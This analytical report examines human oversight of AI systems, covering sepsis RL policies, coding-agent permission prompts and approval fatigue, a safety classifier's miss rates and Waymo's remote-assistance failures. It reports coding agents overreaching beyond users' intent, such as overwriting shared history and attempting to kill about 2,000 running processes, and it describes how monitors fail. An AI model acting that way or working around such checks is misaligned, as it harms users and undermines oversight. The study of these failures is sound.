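Developers use RL for sepsis because they hope it will find better treatments than physicians do. A better policy has to disagree with physicians some of the time, and when it does, it will look wrong to the person overseeing it. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The physician has to tell a new and better decision from a harmful one, and may have no explanation of the policy's choice.

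Some evidence suggests that such a policy is possible. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested the AI Clinician, an RL system for sepsis, on hospital records. The study defined four kinds of hazardous decision, such as giving no fluids to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid. Physicians had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points, and the AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. After the researchers added a penalty for hazardous decisions to its reward and retrained it, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the physicians' figure.

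Nobody gave these doses to patients, and the physicians may have had good reasons that the records don't contain. The retrained system would still have made thousands of hazardous recommendations. An overseer would let all of those through by trusting it completely, but would lose whatever the system did better by relying only on their own judgement.

Suppose a physician and a policy disagree about 20 patients, the policy is right about 15 of them, and every mistake is equally serious. If the physician stops 83% of the bad recommendations and 29% of the good ones, as in the simulation, the physician prevents 0.83 × 5 = 4.15 mistakes and causes 0.29 × 15 = 4.35, so oversight makes the results slightly worse. At these rates, oversight helps only if the policy is right in fewer than about 74% of disagreements.

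Real disagreements are probably harder to judge. The 29% covers all safe recommendations, including many the physicians agreed with, so they would presumably stop more than 29% of the good advice that surprised them. But the mistakes an overseer prevents may be much worse than the ones the overseer causes. Stopping a good dose usually means the patient gets ordinary care, while an extreme overdose can kill. This is a strong reason for physicians to block extreme doses even if the policy is better than they are on average.

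A transparent policy would ease the dilemma only if the overseer could check its reasons. A physician can see, for example, that a system has misread a blood pressure. But if the system's reason is a pattern across thousands of past patients, the physician may understand it and still be unable to tell at the bedside whether it is true.

### What simulators cannot show

A simulator lets researchers repeat the same emergency with many people without hurting anyone. But it differs from real supervision in ways that bias the results in both directions. Drivers in no danger may respond less urgently than they would on a road. They also know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, which may make them respond faster.

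The intensive-care study simplified the work in other ways. Real physicians care for several patients at once, with interruptions and little time, and can watch how a patient responds to one dose before choosing the next. In the simulation, physicians made one decision per patient. They also knew the patient was a mannequin, which may have made it easier to accept a doubtful dose or reject a good one.

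Rare failures are the hardest thing to reproduce. Wang's drivers each met six failures in one drive, and a third of the recommendations to Festor's physicians were dangerous. If a real car failed without warning once in every 1,000 hours, 48 drivers would need to drive 288,000 hours in total to meet six failures each. No laboratory can run that experiment, so researchers have to use records of systems in everyday use to study how people respond after months without a failure.

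## Records of human intervention in systems in use

Companies that make coding agents have unusually detailed records of how people supervise an agent over months of ordinary work. A coding agent is a language model, trained partly by RL, that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a user's computer. Its maker can log each action the agent proposes and whether the user approves it, refuses it or interrupts the agent. Public records of physical systems are less detailed, and their operators often don't disclose how much of the policy comes from RL.

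### From approving to watching

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they saw it going wrong. An agent that asks for permission waits for an answer, so the user can take as long as they like, whereas a user who relies on interrupting has to notice the problem before the command runs.

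In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers compared people who had used the agent a little with people who had used it a lot:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen for other reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

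Users who interrupt 9% of turns still leave most of the work unchecked. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that each user message sets off about ten actions on average. At that rate, a user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions.

Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust was part of the reason. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Nobody stopped the agent during these long turns, but the logs don't record whether anyone was watching.

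### Who stops the agent, and why

The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
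| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| They changed what they wanted | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Few of these interruptions were emergency takeovers. Users most often stepped in to correct the agent when it lacked information or had made a mistake. The second most common reason resembles what Teegavarapu and colleagues found with robot arms, where people intervened once progress had stalled. The rest were mostly changes of plan. An interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent is about to do harm.

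The agent's questions look like the requests for help in the formal models, but only about one in nine sought approval before an action. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. To check whether it does, someone would need to know when it should have asked.

All of these figures come from one company, mostly from one product, and Anthropic's own model classified the sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, the classifier labelled 73% as involving a person. Manual checks showed that it sometimes applied this label when no person was involved, so the true share is probably lower. It labelled only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Programmers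 can test code and restore an earlier version, so the way they supervise agents may differ from how people would supervise them in medicine or driving.

### What a 93% acceptance rate means

People who approve action after action may stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

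Nobody can tell from acceptance rates whether users review prompts carefully without knowing how many prompts they should have refused. If one prompt in 100 proposes something the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who clicks without reading approves 100%.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews those requests in the user's place. It approves about 99% of them, a rate that can't be explained by fatigue because the reviewer is software.

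A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. But about 83% of people approved the command even when they had seen few prompts, which fatigue from that session can't explain. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their daily work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Some may have read the command without understanding it. The dangerous action was written on the screen and the agent was waiting, so nobody had to predict what an opaque policy would do. People who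 approved the command failed to notice the danger or misjudged it, most likely because they weren't paying attention.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than vigilance. However, in the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it, so a plan covers the part of the work they are already thinking about.

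Many users remove the permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had approved in advance every command that begins with the word "python", and such a command can do almost anything. A control that interrupts people too often may give them less oversight than one that rarely interrupts them.

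### A classifier that approves in the user's place

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a classifier to check the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. It serves the same purpose as the learned blockers in games and robots, but it is a language model that follows written rules and doesn't learn from past interventions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. For riskier actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

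The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
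| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be from about 9% to 30%.

When overreaching actions are rare, even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 were overreaching, 100,000 actions would include 100 overreaching actions. The classifier would block 83 of them, along with about 400 harmless actions. These false alarms do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The system returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

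In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would have treated the request as permission for the overwrite, which the user never mentioned. In these cases, the override fails at the judging step because only the user knows what they meant.

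Anthropic writes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The test with planted commands suggests that few people are that careful. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. The test also didn't measure how people perform when they review only a few suspicious cases, though they might do better at this than at reviewing a stream of harmless ones.

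Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. A model also graded the harm.

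### Test pilots and plant operators

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter jet that software can fly. In 2022 and 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force used it to test learned agents, some of them trained by RL. The tests included mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA announced in 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

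These pilots had almost every advantage an overseer can have. They were experts, they could feel the aircraft move, and watching the agent was their whole job. But nobody used the override, so the flights provide no evidence about whether it would have come in time. A few flights without an intervention are also weak evidence about the agent. If no one had to intervene in 20 flights, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 14% per flight.

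People have far more time to intervene in data-centre cooling. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a controller that used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use and chose the settings itself every few minutes. The plant's ordinary control system checked each choice against safety limits, and operators could switch from AI control back to the standard rules at any time. DeepMind later tested controllers that it explicitly described as reinforcement learning on cooling systems in commercial buildings.

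A building warms up slowly, so an operator who notices a problem usually has minutes to act. An opaque policy matters less here because the operator can watch the temperature without having to understand the controller's choice. Stopping is also simple because a safe alternative is ready to take over. The override looks well designed, but there is no public record of its use. Google and DeepMind published the energy savings but not how often operators left AI control or why.

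### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. Its researchers have published work on training driving policies with RL, but the company has not disclosed how much RL contributes to the policy in its cars. Its records are therefore evidence about supervising an automated driver whose policy passengers and helpers can't read, but they may or may not be evidence about RL.

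A Waymo car can request advice from a remote assistant when its software cannot determine with confidence what to do. The assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to Waymo in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

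That ratio works only if cars seldom need help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo did disclose an average one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 to those abroad. This delay matters little when a stationary car is waiting for advice, since a person takes much longer to read a question. It would matter more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

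### Why cars passed stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop when a school bus shows its flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after stopping or slowing down for them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and made the car move off.

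Waymo's account of these events mentions no request for help. The software had a reason to move the car but misread the situation, much like the agent in the formal models that misjudges its own competence and doesn't request help. With no one in the driver's seat and no request to an assistant, nobody could have overridden the car within seconds.

Waymo's engineers could still correct the whole fleet, and opacity delayed their noticing the fault more than it prevented them from repairing it. The first known case was on 22 September, and the company found it through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November, 56 days later. In the meantime, police or school authorities issued 12 citations, and no collisions resulted. The engineers could explain the fault once they investigated, but they had not foreseen how the update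 would affect an older feature.

The problem continued after the update, including in one case where the car requested human help. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and nobody was hurt.

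The car detected the bus, stopped in time and sent the right question. The override failed because the person misjudged the scene, and it turned safe behaviour into an offence. The policy's opacity can't explain the mistake, since the question was about the bus, not the policy. Signal delay probably can't either, because the bus was showing its lights and stop arms throughout, and a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too. The remaining explanations are inattention or missing context, such as a poor camera view, but the investigators have not yet determined the cause.

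Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this car followed it. A rule for when a car should reject advice is hard to design. If the car always acted on its own assessment, there would be no point in asking the assistant. A cautious compromise would be to make the car wait if one person tells it to, but require a second check before it drives past a possible school bus.

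In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. In an earlier letter to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, cited 19 incidents documented in Austin and asked whether the company had stopped operating at the relevant times, as requested. Stopping would have overridden the whole fleet without anyone needing to understand the fault.

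Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the first known case in 2025 didn't lead to a citation either.

### When many cars ask at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the Saturday of the blackout, and that the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

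This can happen quickly. In an invented example, 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. Almost no one waits at 100 questions a minute, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new question waits more than four minutes. Staffing for an average day fails because the same event confuses many cars at once.

Waymo's cars detected uncertainty and requested help, but the answers came too late, and waiting for them was also unsafe. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At a hearing before a committee of city supervisors, Waymo apologised and acknowledged that its hotline for emergency crews had been slow to answer. City officials and the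 company agreed that moving stranded cars depended too much on those crews.

### People at the scene

Remote assistants can't help with a danger unless the car sends them a request. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency number after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. At that speed, a car covers about 21 metres in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in the simulator studies, so even an assistant who had been watching would probably have been too late.

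Police officers at the scene have more context than a remote assistant, but they need a way to command the car. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a California highway patrol car that was weaving across the lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to pass it, and the officer had to physically hold the car back. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled its software over how it handled closed lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

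The officer had noticed the problem, judged it correctly and acted in time, so none of the remedies for opacity or slow reactions would have helped. The override failed because the car didn't treat the signal as an order. The ban worked, but it took far longer than a hand signal and stopped every car to prevent mistakes by a few.

### Harms and rescues that leave no record

A harm is recorded only if someone notices it. The bus in the January case carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A school district without such cameras might report no incidents even if its streets were no safer. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes a file that nobody looks for until a year later, the deletion might go unrecorded until then.

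Two independent checks can give a rough estimate of how much goes unnoticed. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that people caught, or 96%. If it were equally good at catching the rest, its 937 blocks would imply about 978 dangerous commands in total, including 35 that both checks had missed. There were actually 1,053, and both checks had missed 110. The commands that people noticed were evidently easier for the classifier too, so the estimate left out about two thirds of the hidden ones. With real incidents nobody knows the true total, so the same method could underestimate the number missed without anyone realizing it.

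Successful overrides are hard to count because the harm they prevented never happened. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier blocked the commands. This very probably prevented harm, but most interventions are less clear. When a user stops an agent because it seems slow, it might have finished correctly a minute later, or it might have broken something.

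To find out what would have happened without an interruption, a developer could copy the computer's state at that moment and let the agent continue in the copy. With a robotaxi, the developer would have to simulate what every other driver and pedestrian would have done, and the answer would depend on those guesses.
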